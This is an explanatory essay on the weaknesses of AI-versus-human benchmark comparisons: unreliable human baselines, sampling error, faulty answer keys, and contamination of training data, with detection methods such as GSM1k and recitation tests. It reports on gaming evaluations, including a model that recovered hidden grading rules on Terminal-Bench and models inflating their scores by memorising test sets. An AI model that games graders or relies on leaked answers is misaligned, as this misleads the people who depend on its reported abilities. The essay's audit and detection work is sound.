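The human scores also differed in how they were collected. For the six parts that paid $23.75, Wang and colleagues hired workers on Mechanical Turk and let them practise on up to 30 examples, with a button that revealed the right answer. Only workers who had tried at least five examples and scored at or above the median went on to the real questions. Five workers answered each question, and the team took the majority answer. ReCoRD's creators used 2,257 workers. Declerck and colleagues suggest that the low pay may be one reason systems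 outscore people by so much on that task.

On CB, people did a different task from the systems. They rated on a seven-point scale how certain a speaker was that a statement was true or false, and Wang and colleagues converted the ratings into the three answers that systems choose from.

For the WiC score, the researchers averaged individual scores, which ranged from 79% to 82%, rather than taking a majority vote. These people had no dictionary definitions to work from, and the task is hard to do consistently without them. At a conference in Copenhagen in 2022, Declerck and colleagues gave six WiC questions to 25 participants. One question asks whether "line" has the same meaning in a sentence about a dead phone line and in the phrase "a dedicated line". The answer in the key is yes, but 14 of the 25 said no, so a majority vote would also have been marked wrong.

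MultiRC deserves the most attention because it accounts for most of DeBERTa's advantage over people in the first "superhuman" SuperGLUE result. The human score of 81.8 is the majority vote of four native speakers, whose pay is unknown. Wang and colleagues note that the score comes from an earlier, smaller release of the test set. The four people therefore answered only some of the questions that DeBERTa did, although Declerck and colleagues count them as having answered the full set.

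Screening, practice, majority voting and the selection of tasks raised the human scores instead. Wang and colleagues dropped some tasks as too easy for BERT, including one that asks whether two similar sentences mean the same thing, on which BERT scored 91.9% and people 84%. They called their human baselines for the dropped tasks conservative, and warned that the scores depend on how clear the instructions were and how hard the workers tried. The same warning applies to most of the tasks they kept, since they tested people on them in much the same way.

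The original SQuAD has at least three workers' answers to each question. Scoring one of them against the rest puts people at a disadvantage, because a system can match any of the answers, while a person's answer can match only the others. If any two sensible answers had a 60% chance of being an exact match, and the matches were independent, a response would match at least one of two answers 84% of the time and at least one of three about 94% of the time. Real matches cluster on the easy questions, so the true effect is smaller. But the first systems to pass the human exact-match score, in January 2018, did so by less than half a point, and a much smaller disadvantage than the one in this example would account for that.

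Workers on the original SQuAD earned $9 an hour and were advised to answer five questions every two minutes. For SQuAD 2.0, the researchers allowed a minute per question, collected an average of nearly five answers to each, and used the majority answer as the human answer. The human exact-match score rose from 82.3% to 86.8%, although the new test was much harder for systems. The better procedure probably explains part of the rise. The unanswerable questions may explain some of it too, because a person who marks a question as unanswerable can't lose credit by highlighting an extra word.

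Declerck and colleagues conclude that there is "no real evidence" that the language models of 2023 were superhuman. They add that the claim that people were still better is just as unproven until someone tests both properly. A flawed baseline weakens the evidence that models are ahead, but it doesn't show that people are.

### How much 100 questions can show

BoolQ, SuperGLUE's set of yes-or-no questions, shows how little a small sample can settle. People scored 89.0% on 100 questions, and the best of the five leading systems scored 92.4% on all 3,245. If Wang and colleagues had happened to draw a different 100 questions, people might well have scored 86% or 92%. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For a proportion *p* of right answers on *n* questions, it is:

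standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.89 × 0.11 / 100) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points

A 95% range is about two standard errors either way, so the sample is compatible with a human score from about 83% to 95% on the full test. The system's score has a standard error of only 0.5 points because it answered many more questions. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(3.1² + 0.5²) ≈ 3.2 points, and the lead of 3.4 points is barely larger. If people and the system were equally good, a gap at least this wide in either direction would occur more than a quarter of the time.

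About 350 human-answered questions would have been enough to distinguish a 3.4-point lead from chance. Publishing the system's score on the same 100 questions would have taken even less work and made the comparison fairer, because an unusually easy or hard sample would then have affected both scores.

Human leads can be equally doubtful. On COPA, people scored 100% and the best system scored 99.4%, but the human score again came from a sample of 100 questions. A group exactly as accurate as the system would get all 100 right more than half the time. On WSC, people answered the whole test, and their lead of 1.4 points amounts to two questions out of 146.

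The standard error accounts only for chance variation in the sample. On ReCoRD, where people answered 10,000 questions, it is about a quarter of a point, and the best system beats the human score by 4.7 points. Chance can't explain that gap, but poorly paid workers hurrying through the questions might, and no formula can correct for that.

### The baselines for MMLU, MATH and GPQA

The expert score for MMLU, 89.8%, has no standard error because it is an estimate, not a test result. A small change in the educated guesses behind it could change who is ahead. If the 57 subjects counted equally and the guesses were two points too low in ten of them, the true figure would be about 90.15%, just above Gemini Ultra's 90.04%.

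For MATH, the same research group gave six university students 20 problems and an hour to solve them by hand. The student who dislikes mathematics solved 8, while the three-time olympiad gold medallist and another student with long experience of competitions each solved 18. Each problem was worth five percentage points, and the medallist's 90% has a standard error of almost seven points. OpenAI's o1, which scored 94.8%, would be expected to solve 19 of the 20, one more than the medallist. The students' results show how widely people differ, from 40% to 90%, but they can't establish a human level to within a few points.

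GPQA Diamond has a different weakness, because experts' answers helped decide which questions it would contain. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which introduces a set of short puzzles that people can solve without tools, gives enough detail to show the effect of such selection. Four people attempted each of 315 candidate questions and got 80.3% of the answers right. The researchers then removed every question that fewer than three of the four had solved, and kept 136 of the rest. The same people's answers to those 136 were 90.8% correct. The score rose because the questions they found hardest were gone. Since at least three of the four had solved every remaining question, the score could not have been below 75%. A new group of people would probably score less than 90.8% on the finished set, because some questions will have survived thanks to a lucky answer.

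The Diamond questions went through a similar filter, usually described as requiring two experts to both answer each question correctly. Some questions must have been included even though an expert missed them, because Stanford HAI gives a score of 81.2% for the experts who validated the questions, and a strict rule would have given 100%. For example, two experts would average about 81% if both were right on 62% of the questions and only one was right on the rest. Even a looser rule favours questions that these particular experts could answer, so 81.2% is probably higher than other experts of the same standard would score.

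OpenAI's experts scored 69.7%, which fits that explanation, since they played no part in choosing the questions. The two groups may also have differed in skill, effort or time, so selection may not explain the whole 11.5-point difference. The filter lowered the scores of people outside the field, since a question was included only if most of them got it wrong. The gap between experts and outsiders is therefore wider on Diamond than it would be on graduate-level science questions in general.

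### Two human figures that are hard to trace

Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, which specialists wrote to be harder than anything in MMLU. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe a large gap between models and "the expert human frontier", but they give no human score. *ReThinker* (2026), which presents a system for scientific reasoning, states that human experts average over 90% on the benchmark and xAI's Grok-4 about 25%. It does not identify any experts, sample of questions or test behind the human figure.

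The 90% might be a guess at how specialists would do on questions from their own field. It can't be a typical expert's score on the whole exam, since nobody specializes in dozens of subjects. Phan and colleagues rejected proposed questions that leading models answered correctly, so those models were bound to do badly on the rest. The 2025 gap was therefore between a human figure of unknown origin and model scores lowered by the selection. Models have improved enormously on this exam since then, and one will eventually pass 90%. Without a record of people sitting the exam, that would not show that the model had surpassed human experts.

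The problem with SWE-bench Verified is how its scores are presented. In this benchmark, a model receives the code of a real software project and a description of a fault, and has to write a fix. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* states that performance rose from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025, but later in the same chapter it gives the top leaderboard score in February 2026 as 76.8%.

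The two figures are on different scales. The first accompanies a chart that shows each model's score as a percentage of the human baseline, and the second is the share of faults the model fixed. Neither the chart nor its note gives the human baseline or identifies the people it is based on, but if a score of 76.8% appears as "close to 100%" of the human level, the baseline must be around 80%. This estimate is rough because the leaderboard ranking covers only models that used one standard set of tools, and the chart may use a higher score from another set-up.

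This distinction is easy to miss. The Decoder (2026), a news site, reported that performance on the benchmark "jumped from 60 to nearly 100 percent in a single year". A reader would reasonably conclude that models could fix almost every fault, but the leading entry on that leaderboard failed on nearly one in four. Stanford HAI's sentence makes this mistake easy to make because it gives the percentages without repeating what they are percentages of.

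### Testing people and models together

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by giving people and models the same questions in the same study, but the conditions still need checking. On LongBench v2, the best model beat human experts by four points, but the experts had only 15 minutes per question, and the documents range from about 8,000 words to two million. At a normal reading speed of 250 words a minute, a person reads fewer than 4,000 words in that time, so the experts had to skim or search even the shortest documents, while a model can process most of the documents in full. The result is good evidence that models are faster at this work, but little evidence of which side understands a long document better once both have read it. With 503 questions in the test, a four-point lead is also not much larger than chance could produce.

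In *Watson & Holmes*, Leelawat and Griffin (2026) tried to make the task more natural by adapting a detective board game. Players receive the evidence of a case piece by piece and answer questions about it in their own words. An automatic grader, checked against human markers, scored the answers. Over nine months of 2025, the models rose from the bottom quarter of the human comparison group to about the top 5%. About half of the gain came from steady improvement between releases, and the rest came with the switch to reasoning models. The models did relatively worse on the longer cases, of up to 4,000 words. Reasoning models had an advantage early in a case, when there was little evidence.

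A model's rank among people is more informative than a comparison with their average, because it reflects how much people vary. But the rank is less precise when the group is small. In a group of 40 players, the top 5% is two people, so one more strong player could noticeably lower a model's rank.

*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of choosing maintenance work for industrial equipment, supports the claim that some models are better than the average member of its small human panel, but not that any are better than the best member. Nine people and 29 models answered the same 40 questions. The average person scored 45.0%, the best person 67.5% and the best model 80.0%. Six models were significantly better than the average person. Seven scored above the best person, by at most five questions, but none of those leads was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making 29 comparisons.

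Models and people may also get different numbers of attempts. *CREBench* (2026) has models and human experts analyse compiled programs to work out the encryption inside them. Both groups faced the same 48 challenges, but the researchers scored the models on three tries per challenge (pass@3) and the people on one. If a model had an independent 50% chance of solving each challenge on each try, allowing three tries would raise its expected score from 50% to 87.5%.

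*TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, gives this kind of advantage to people instead. Its creators recruited 24 researchers with experience directly related to the tasks and paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two worked on each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant, and the best attempt became the human baseline. If two experts each had a 50% chance of success and their results were independent, at least one would succeed 75% of the time. The baseline is one of the best-documented available, but it is deliberately demanding, so a system that falls short of it may still be better than the typical expert on the panel.

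### Are the gaps now too large for this to matter?

Many of these doubts concern cases where models lead humans by a few points. Someone defending the "AI surpasses humans" headline could accept all of them and reply that models have since moved so far ahead that no correction to the human score would change the result.

On GPQA Diamond, models clearly outscore the kind of expert researchers have tested. Models reached 93% in 2025, nearly 12 points above the validating experts and 23 above OpenAI's group. A 12-point gap is too large to come from sampling error on 198 questions, and the way the questions were selected probably inflated the validating experts' score. The leading specialist in each narrow topic might still beat 93% if given a good reason to try hard. The comparison also doesn't show whether the answer key is correct or whether the models had already seen the questions.

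A wide gap between model and human scores doesn't by itself show that a model has surpassed humans, because the choice of people can shift the human score just as much. The best MMLU result before GPT-4 was 41 points above the crowdworkers' score but 15 points below the expert estimate. Kang and colleagues found differences of up to 24 points when the same participants answered the same questions and only the viewing conditions changed.

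Models can't outscore people by much on several of the older tests. Even a perfect score on MMLU would be only 10.2 points above the expert estimate. On SuperGLUE, models still lead people by only about 1.5 points, and that lead depends on human scores from small samples and underpaid workers.

The human baseline stops mattering when a model gets a perfect score. GPT-5.2 solved every problem on the 2025 AIME, so no group of people, however skilled or well paid, could have scored higher. Some very strong students might have equalled it, since the test has only 30 problems.

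## Errors in the answer key and the real ceiling

Someone who answers every question correctly will still score below 100% if the answer key has errors. Experts who rechecked MMLU estimated that about 6.5% of its questions are faulty, and an audit of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam found published evidence against about 29% of the answers. Such faults can also put a model ahead of a person who knows more. Correcting them usually raises model scores, in one case by about 30 points. It also reorders models whose scores were close.

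### What 50 wrong answers do to a score

If the answer key to a 1,000-question test is wrong on 50 questions, a test-taker who is always right matches the key on the other 950 and scores 95%, which is the real ceiling. A model that scores 97% has matched the key on 970 questions. At most 950 of those matches can come from correctly keyed questions, so the model must have given the same wrong answer as the key at least 20 times. If it also missed 10 of the correctly keyed questions, it matched 30 wrong answers. It would then have made at least 40 mistakes and still scored two percentage points higher than a test-taker who made none.

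The ceiling is higher if the 50 questions are ambiguous. If each has two defensible answers and the key accepts only one, a careful expert would match the key on about half of them and score about 97.5%. A model's score of 97% would then need no special explanation.

In *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026), a test of applied mathematics, a wrong answer key reversed the ranking of models on one task. The key used an incorrect speed copied from a published solution. Twelve models that worked out the right speed scored about 50% on the task, and the two that gave the incorrect one scored 100%.

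Chance probably doesn't explain 20 matches with wrong answers. A model guessing at random on 50 four-option questions would match the key 12 or 13 times on average, and 20 or more times in only about 1.4% of cases. A model that knows the right answers would match these wrong answers even less often.

A more likely cause is that the model has learned the habits of the people who wrote the key. In one question from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, a $20,000 car loses value "at a constant rate of 21% per year" for three years. The answer in the key is $7,400, which comes from subtracting 21% of the original price each year. Subtracting 21% of the remaining value each year, as accountants and car dealers usually would, gives about $9,861. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) found that many GSM8K answers apply percentages to the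 original amount. A model trained on GSM8K's practice problems, some of which were used to train GPT-4, can learn this convention and gain points for it.

The remaining cause is contamination, in which the model has seen the answer key and repeats it, including its mistakes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) reports that one reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) agreed with wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land considers this consistent with contamination or heavy tuning to the benchmark.

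Correcting a key can also show that a model was not repeating the old key's errors. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) covers tests in which a model identifies which meaning a word has in a sentence. After people corrected 211 labels, GPT-5.5 gained 190 items and lost 5, so it had not been repeating the old key on those items. The result may slightly favor the model, because a panel of models chose which items people rechecked, and such a panel is likely to pick items where models already disagree with the key.

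### How many questions are faulty

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts recheck 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The experts checked, in order, whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the answer key listed that option. Where possible, they traced the question to its original source. More than 9% of the 5,700 questions in the rechecked set, called MMLU-Redux, were faulty. Weighting the subjects by size gives an estimated error rate of 6.49% for the whole benchmark.

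Virology was by far the worst subject, with faults in 57 of the 100 questions. About a third had the wrong answer in the key, perhaps because software had misread the source. Truong and colleagues give a chemistry question that shows how this can happen. The right answer, 56.6 seconds, was originally the second option. In MMLU, a line from the question became the first option and pushed the others down, but the key still points to the second option, which is now 72.0 seconds.

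If a test-taker who knew every right answer lost a point on each faulty question, MMLU's ceiling would be about 93.5%. The real ceiling is probably somewhat higher, because some faulty questions are only unclear, and a sensible reader can often guess the answer in the key. Either way, o1's score of 92.3% left little room for improvement.

The faults put models at a disadvantage when their MMLU scores are compared with the expert estimate of 89.8%. That estimate comes largely from marks in real exams, which presumably had better keys. Suppose the same experts took MMLU itself and matched its key on 89.8% of the sound questions and 40% of the faulty ones. They would score about 86.6%, and Gemini Ultra's lead over them would grow from a quarter of a point to more than three points.

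Gema and colleagues also compared ten leading models before and after removing the faulty questions. In virology, their scores rose from 55–60% to 86–93%. Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on a whole leaderboard before the removal and first among these ten models after it, but those ranks aren't comparable. Among the ten, it rose from eighth to a four-way tie for first. With only 43 sound virology questions left, three questions separated first place from last.

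One of their results, GPT-4's fall from 91% to 43% on human sexuality, can't be due to errors in the answer key. Removing faulty questions from a set of 100 could lower the score that far only if at least 84 were faulty, and the team doesn't list this subject among those with more than 10% faulty. A problem with how GPT-4's answers were collected or graded is more likely.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from fifteen older tests. They gave every question to several leading models and inspected by hand each one that at least one model appeared to get wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the key and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete, such as a problem with ten cattle stalls in one sentence and twenty in the next. They call the results "platinum" benchmarks, on which a score of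 100% should be possible. Their count of faults is a minimum, because they would not have inspected a question if every model gave the same wrong answer as the key.

| Test | Questions sampled | Faulty | Share of apparent model errors caused by the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 300 | 30 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 300 | 27 | 48% |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 5% |
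| TabFact (checking statements against a table) | 200 | 30 | 75% |
| Winograd WSC (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 10% |

People often give GSM8K's error rate as 5%, and Vendrow et al. and Truong et al. both repeat that figure. But the counts in their own papers, 27 of 300 and 88 of 997, come to about 9%.

Vendrow and colleagues corrected or removed between 47 and 90 of 250 questions on each of three reading tests, including SQuAD 2.0. Most of these questions were too open-ended for the key to list every acceptable answer. Others made little sense, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which a crowdworker made by changing one word of an answerable question. The open-ended questions add to the advantage that systems trained on SQuAD's answers have over people.

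Cleaning GSM8K also changed the ranking of models. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 was third from last on the original questions and second on the corrected ones. When most leading models score about 95%, a handful of bad questions can affect their ranking more than the real differences between them.

### Why hard tests collect wrong answers

A test-maker who wants hard questions may keep only those that leading models fail. This also selects for questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. If people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and models solve 80% of the other 950, the filter keeps 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 bad ones. Filtering alone has raised the error rate from 5% to about 21%.

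*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) finds the same effect in tests of image recognition, where screening for pictures that models get wrong gathers mislabelled ones.

Humanity's Last Exam used a filter of this kind. FutureHouse audited the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with outside experts and one of its AI systems for searching scientific literature. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, the audit found that peer-reviewed research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's own reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

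The 29% is disputable, since published papers can be wrong and a specialist may know something they omit. The exam's creators later ran their own check, in which experts disagreed with 18% of the answers in a similar group of questions, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count an answer as disputed. Even at 18%, an expert who was always right would score about 82% on these questions. The figure of over 90% that people cite for human experts therefore can't describe performance on this part of the exam as originally published.

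Corrections to the physics questions changed model scores even more. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that the average score over four tries rose from 47.3% to 78.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 47.0% to 75.7% for Claude Fable 5, both with access to tools. Their ranking stayed the same, but the uncorrected exam had made both models look much weaker at physics than they were. On three other physics tests, built from public sources, auditors examined 152 apparent model errors and attributed 148 to the test or its grading.

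Audits like this one are biased in the model's favor if the auditors look only at answers that the software marked wrong, because they will find points the model should have gained but none it should have lost. A model that gave the same wrong answer as the key keeps its point unless the auditors also correct the key and rescore every answer.

Tests of longer practical tasks have the same problem. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) covers five of them, including SWE-bench Verified, and finds that removing suspect tasks raises the average score on each by enough to affect rankings.

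### Finding suspect questions from the pattern of answers

Checking thousands of questions by hand is expensive, so Truong and colleagues developed a way to decide which ones experts should look at first. They start from a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, containing 1 where the model's answer matched the key and 0 where it didn't. They then assume that a model's total score is a fair summary of its ability. This leads to the Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together:

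probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and a model one unit better has a 73% chance. Since better models should do better on every question, models that get one question right should tend to do better on the others. A wrong answer key can reverse this pattern. Suppose 36 of 40 strong models and 20 of 40 weak ones know the answer to a question. If the key is wrong, perhaps 2 of the strong models and 8 of the weak ones will match it, so the models marked correct on this question will tend to do worse on the others.

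The team calculated each question's average correlation with all the others and flagged the questions with the lowest values. A sound question can also have a low correlation if it needs a different skill from the rest of the test, so experts decide which flagged questions are bad.

Experts reviewed only the 50 most suspect questions on each of nine benchmarks. The share of those 50 that were faulty, called precision@50, was highest on GSM8K, at 84% (42 questions).

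Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* misreports these results as error rates ranging from 2% on MMLU's mathematics questions to 42% on GSM8K. The numbers are counts of faulty questions, so the correct range is from 2 in 50 to 42 in 50. The team chose those questions because they looked wrong, so the figures don't describe whole benchmarks. Truong and colleagues print the counts beside each bar of their chart, and the AI Index has the same kind of chart with percent signs after the numbers. Some of these are odd numbers, such as 9, 23 and 31, which can't be percentages of 50 questions because each question is worth 2%. The Stanford AI Lab's own account of the research confirms that the numbers are counts.

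The paper's error rate for GSM8K as a whole depends on what counts as a fault. The 88 faulty questions already known and the 16 that the expert added make up about 10% of the 997 questions. When the team also checked the first 100 questions for grading problems, about 30 were invalid, but in nearly all of those the question and key were fine. The grading software had marked right answers wrong because of their format, such as $7.00 where the key had $7. Different software would remove most of those faults without changes to the questions.

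A second misreading appears in Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), which says that 5% of thousands of benchmarks could have serious flaws. In the paper, 5% is the usual figure for the share of GSM8K questions that are faulty. The team studied nine benchmarks and did not estimate how many benchmarks overall are flawed.

Precision@50 also doesn't measure how many of the unflagged questions are faulty. In Land's audit, which uses a related method, 81% of flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged ones. If the unflagged group is large, 3% can still be a lot of questions.

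### Telling the model's errors from the test's

Vendrow and colleagues' approach compares the answers of several strong models with the key. The key may be wrong if the models agree on a different answer, and the question may be ambiguous if they disagree among themselves. But agreement between models doesn't prove the key wrong, because they learn from similar text and can share a mistake. In one pronoun question, somebody stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea "because it got full of ink". The key correctly identifies "it" as the coffee, but most of the models tested in early 2025 chose the pen.

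An expert therefore has to work out the answer independently or trace it to its source. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a later revision of Humanity's Last Exam, separates faults in the question, the answer and the worked solution. A flawed solution that reaches the right answer needs fixing, but it doesn't affect scores if grading depends only on the answer.

Experts who check answer keys also make mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues' sample of high-school mathematics shared 100 questions with MMLU-Redux. The two teams disagreed about only one, where an MMLU-Redux expert had replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Agreement was weaker in virology and human sexuality, so the counts of faulty questions in those subjects are less certain.

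AI systems can speed up the search for errors, but their results still need checking. In 2024, the best set-up that Gema and colleagues tried caught about 84% of faulty MMLU questions but also raised a great many false alarms. A year later, OpenAI's o1 was correct on 98% of the GSM8K questions it called invalid, though the test was easier and o1 was given sample answers. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, AI judges missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found.

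If an error looks like the model's own, researchers can check by writing new questions of the same type and seeing whether the model fails again. Vendrow and colleagues noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked how many six-seat buses 4,422 pupils need, correctly calculated that the answer was exactly 737 but then rounded up to 738. They used a program to generate similar problems with answers known to be correct, and the model made the same mistake on 20% of those whose answer was a prime number.

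Correcting the answer key is manageable for a small test. The best average score on GPQA Diamond in 2025 was 93%, which leaves the equivalent of about 14 of its 198 questions marked wrong, few enough for specialists to check one by one. They should also check a random sample of the questions the model apparently got right, because some of its answers may match errors in the key. The corrections then have to be applied to every model's score and, if the individual human answers still exist, to the human score.

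## Checking whether the model had seen the questions

A model that saw a test's questions in training may recall the answers rather than work them out. In November 2026, for example, researchers reported that one public model could recite 80% of the GSM8K test, including the answers. But when another team wrote a new test to match GSM8K, the strongest models of 2024 did about as well on it as on the original. AI systems have since reached gold-medal standard, and then full marks, at mathematics olympiads with newly written problems. Having seen the questions can therefore explain some narrow leads over people on old public tests, but not the general rise of scores to human level.

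### How questions get into training data

Developers train language models on text from much of the public internet, so any benchmark that people can download may end up in the training data. In the simplest case, the data includes a copy of the test file, but it may also include web pages that solve or discuss the questions, or practice sets that imitate the benchmark. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that deleting the original questions can still leave paraphrases, fragments of solutions and synthetic data (text written by another model). Translated questions are even harder to spot.

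*Measuring what Matters* (2025) considers contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. It also describes a subtler problem, in which researchers keep whichever techniques raise the score on a popular benchmark and their methods gradually come to fit that benchmark. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), published in February, cited leakage into training data and flaws in the grading tests as reasons for dropping that benchmark of software repair.

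A developer could also train a model on test questions deliberately, and outsiders can rarely prove or disprove it. In April 2025, days after Meta released its Llama 4 models, an anonymous post alleged that the company had mixed benchmark test sets into the last stage of training. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied it. But Meta had entered an unreleased version of Llama 4, tuned for conversation, in a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two chatbots. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Using different models makes the published scores a poor guide to the released ones, but it isn't evidence of contamination. Meta has not published the training data, so the allegation remains unresolved.

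### Searching the training data

Developers usually try to remove test questions from the training text by searching it for matching strings, such as 13 consecutive words that also occur in a test question. This catches copies but misses rewordings. For example, "A train covers 60 miles in an hour and a half. What is its average speed?" and "Find the mean speed of a coach that takes 90 minutes to go 60 miles." are the same problem, with the answer 40 miles an hour, but the longest string they share is "60 miles".

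Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much such filters miss, using Olmo 3, a model with public training data. They converted the test questions and a large sample of the training text into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. An AI model then judged whether the closest pairs amounted to the same task. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one such match in the training data, as did 76% of the problems from the competitive programming site CodeForces. The best single filter would have removed only 6.5% of the matches.

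Some of these duplicates are ordinary course material rather than leaks. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which is a standard exercise for beginners. But the team found about half the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, word for word in data used for Olmo's reinforcement learning. The Olmo developers have since fixed the error. Researchers could find it only because the data were public, so the finding doesn't suggest that closed models have less test material in their training data.

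Some developers now combine both kinds of search. For *IronLLM* (2026), a family of small models, the developers looked for shared five-word sequences, giving rare ones more weight, and used embeddings to find similar questions in the fine-tuning data. A match can show that a question was in the data, but not how much its presence there raised the score.

### Testing the model itself

Most companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in what a model writes. The most direct sign is recitation. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, tested four base models, which have learned from large amounts of text but not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. The method has three steps:

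1. Give the model a few solved examples and one test question.
2. Let it keep writing after it has answered.
3. Compare any further questions it writes with the rest of the test set.

A question counts as leaked only if the model reproduces all of it, including any answer options and the answer in the key. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval (a set of short programming problems), 80% of GSM8K, 35% of the main GPQA set and 7% of MMLU. It also copied a typing error, "examble". It is hard to see how a model could do this without having trained on the test. But a model may also have seen questions that it doesn't reproduce.

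The team then marked every leaked question wrong and recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last of the four models. DeepSeek's model lost 1.5 points and Tencent's lost 1.3. The adjusted score is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of ability, because a model might have solved many of the leaked questions without having seen them. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score drops from 91% to 17%, which almost certainly understates how well it would do on new problems.

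Qin and colleagues found weaker signs of the same problem in a finished model, Kimi-K3.1-Pro. One task on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer work, is to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, with no vocal ranges specified. When the team asked the model to list its instructions, it included the four ranges that the hidden grading software checks. Choir ranges are fairly standard, so the model could have guessed them. But an AI judge found hidden rules in the model's ordinary work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the previous version.

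Another method is to show the model a question, the right answer and all but one of the wrong options, then ask for the text of the missing one. Many wrong options would be plausible, so an exact match suggests that the model has seen the question before. But options often follow a pattern. If the visible ones are 10, 20 and 40, then 30 is a reasonable guess. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tests the method on newly generated questions and suggests that such patterns may have helped models guess correctly. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence of memorization unless testers compare it with the rate on questions that no model can have seen.

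A third method is to reword the questions and see whether the score falls. A drop may mean the model relied on the original wording, but the new version may also be harder. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) shows that the method can also miss contamination. Singh wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four options and an arbitrary right answer that nobody could work out. Singh then trained pairs of models, giving each member of a pair the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared their scores on the same tasks. Having seen the answers raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 points with the original wording and by 3.2 to 10.3 points with the tasks reworded, so a rewording test would have missed almost all of this contamination. The size of the gain doesn't carry over to real benchmarks, where models can often work out the answer without having seen it.

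Testers can also measure the probability a model assigns to the text of a test, on the theory that it will be higher for text the model saw in training. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reports that systematic evaluations have found such signals can be weak in modern models.

### Writing a fresh test: GSM1k

The most convincing check is to write a new test of equal difficulty and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their employer, Scale AI, paid people to write new word problems without help from any language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote one that needed a given number of steps. Other people solved the new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. After further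 checks and a final selection to match the size of the answers in GSM8K, 1,205 of the original 2,108 problems remained and became the new test, GSM1k.

A drop in scores could mean that GSM1k was harder, so the team compared the two tests in several ways. Nineteen people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, and 4.4 GSM1k problems in the same time. Two older models, trained on text that predates GSM8K, did about equally well on both tests.

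The worst-affected models scored 8 points lower on GSM1k. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's did worse on the new test at nearly every model size, while the GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. For a model that scores about 90%, chance alone could produce a gap of 2 points between tests of this size, so the study can't rule out a small effect on the strongest models.

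It also doesn't show that those models had never seen GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues think that strong models can solve new problems of this kind whether or not they have seen the old ones. They point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and that the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even models whose scores dropped could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K but still got more than half of GSM1k right.

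Contamination probably explains only part of the drops. Models that assigned the GSM8K text a higher probability tended to have larger drops on GSM1k, with clear exceptions. The Llemma models' scores hardly dropped, although their public training data contain a few GSM8K problems. Another model had one of the largest drops but did not assign the text an especially high probability. Its developers may have passed on GSM8K's solution methods indirectly, through a second model that graded its reasoning. Developers can also raise a GSM8K score by training on similar problems, or by releasing whichever version does best on the test.

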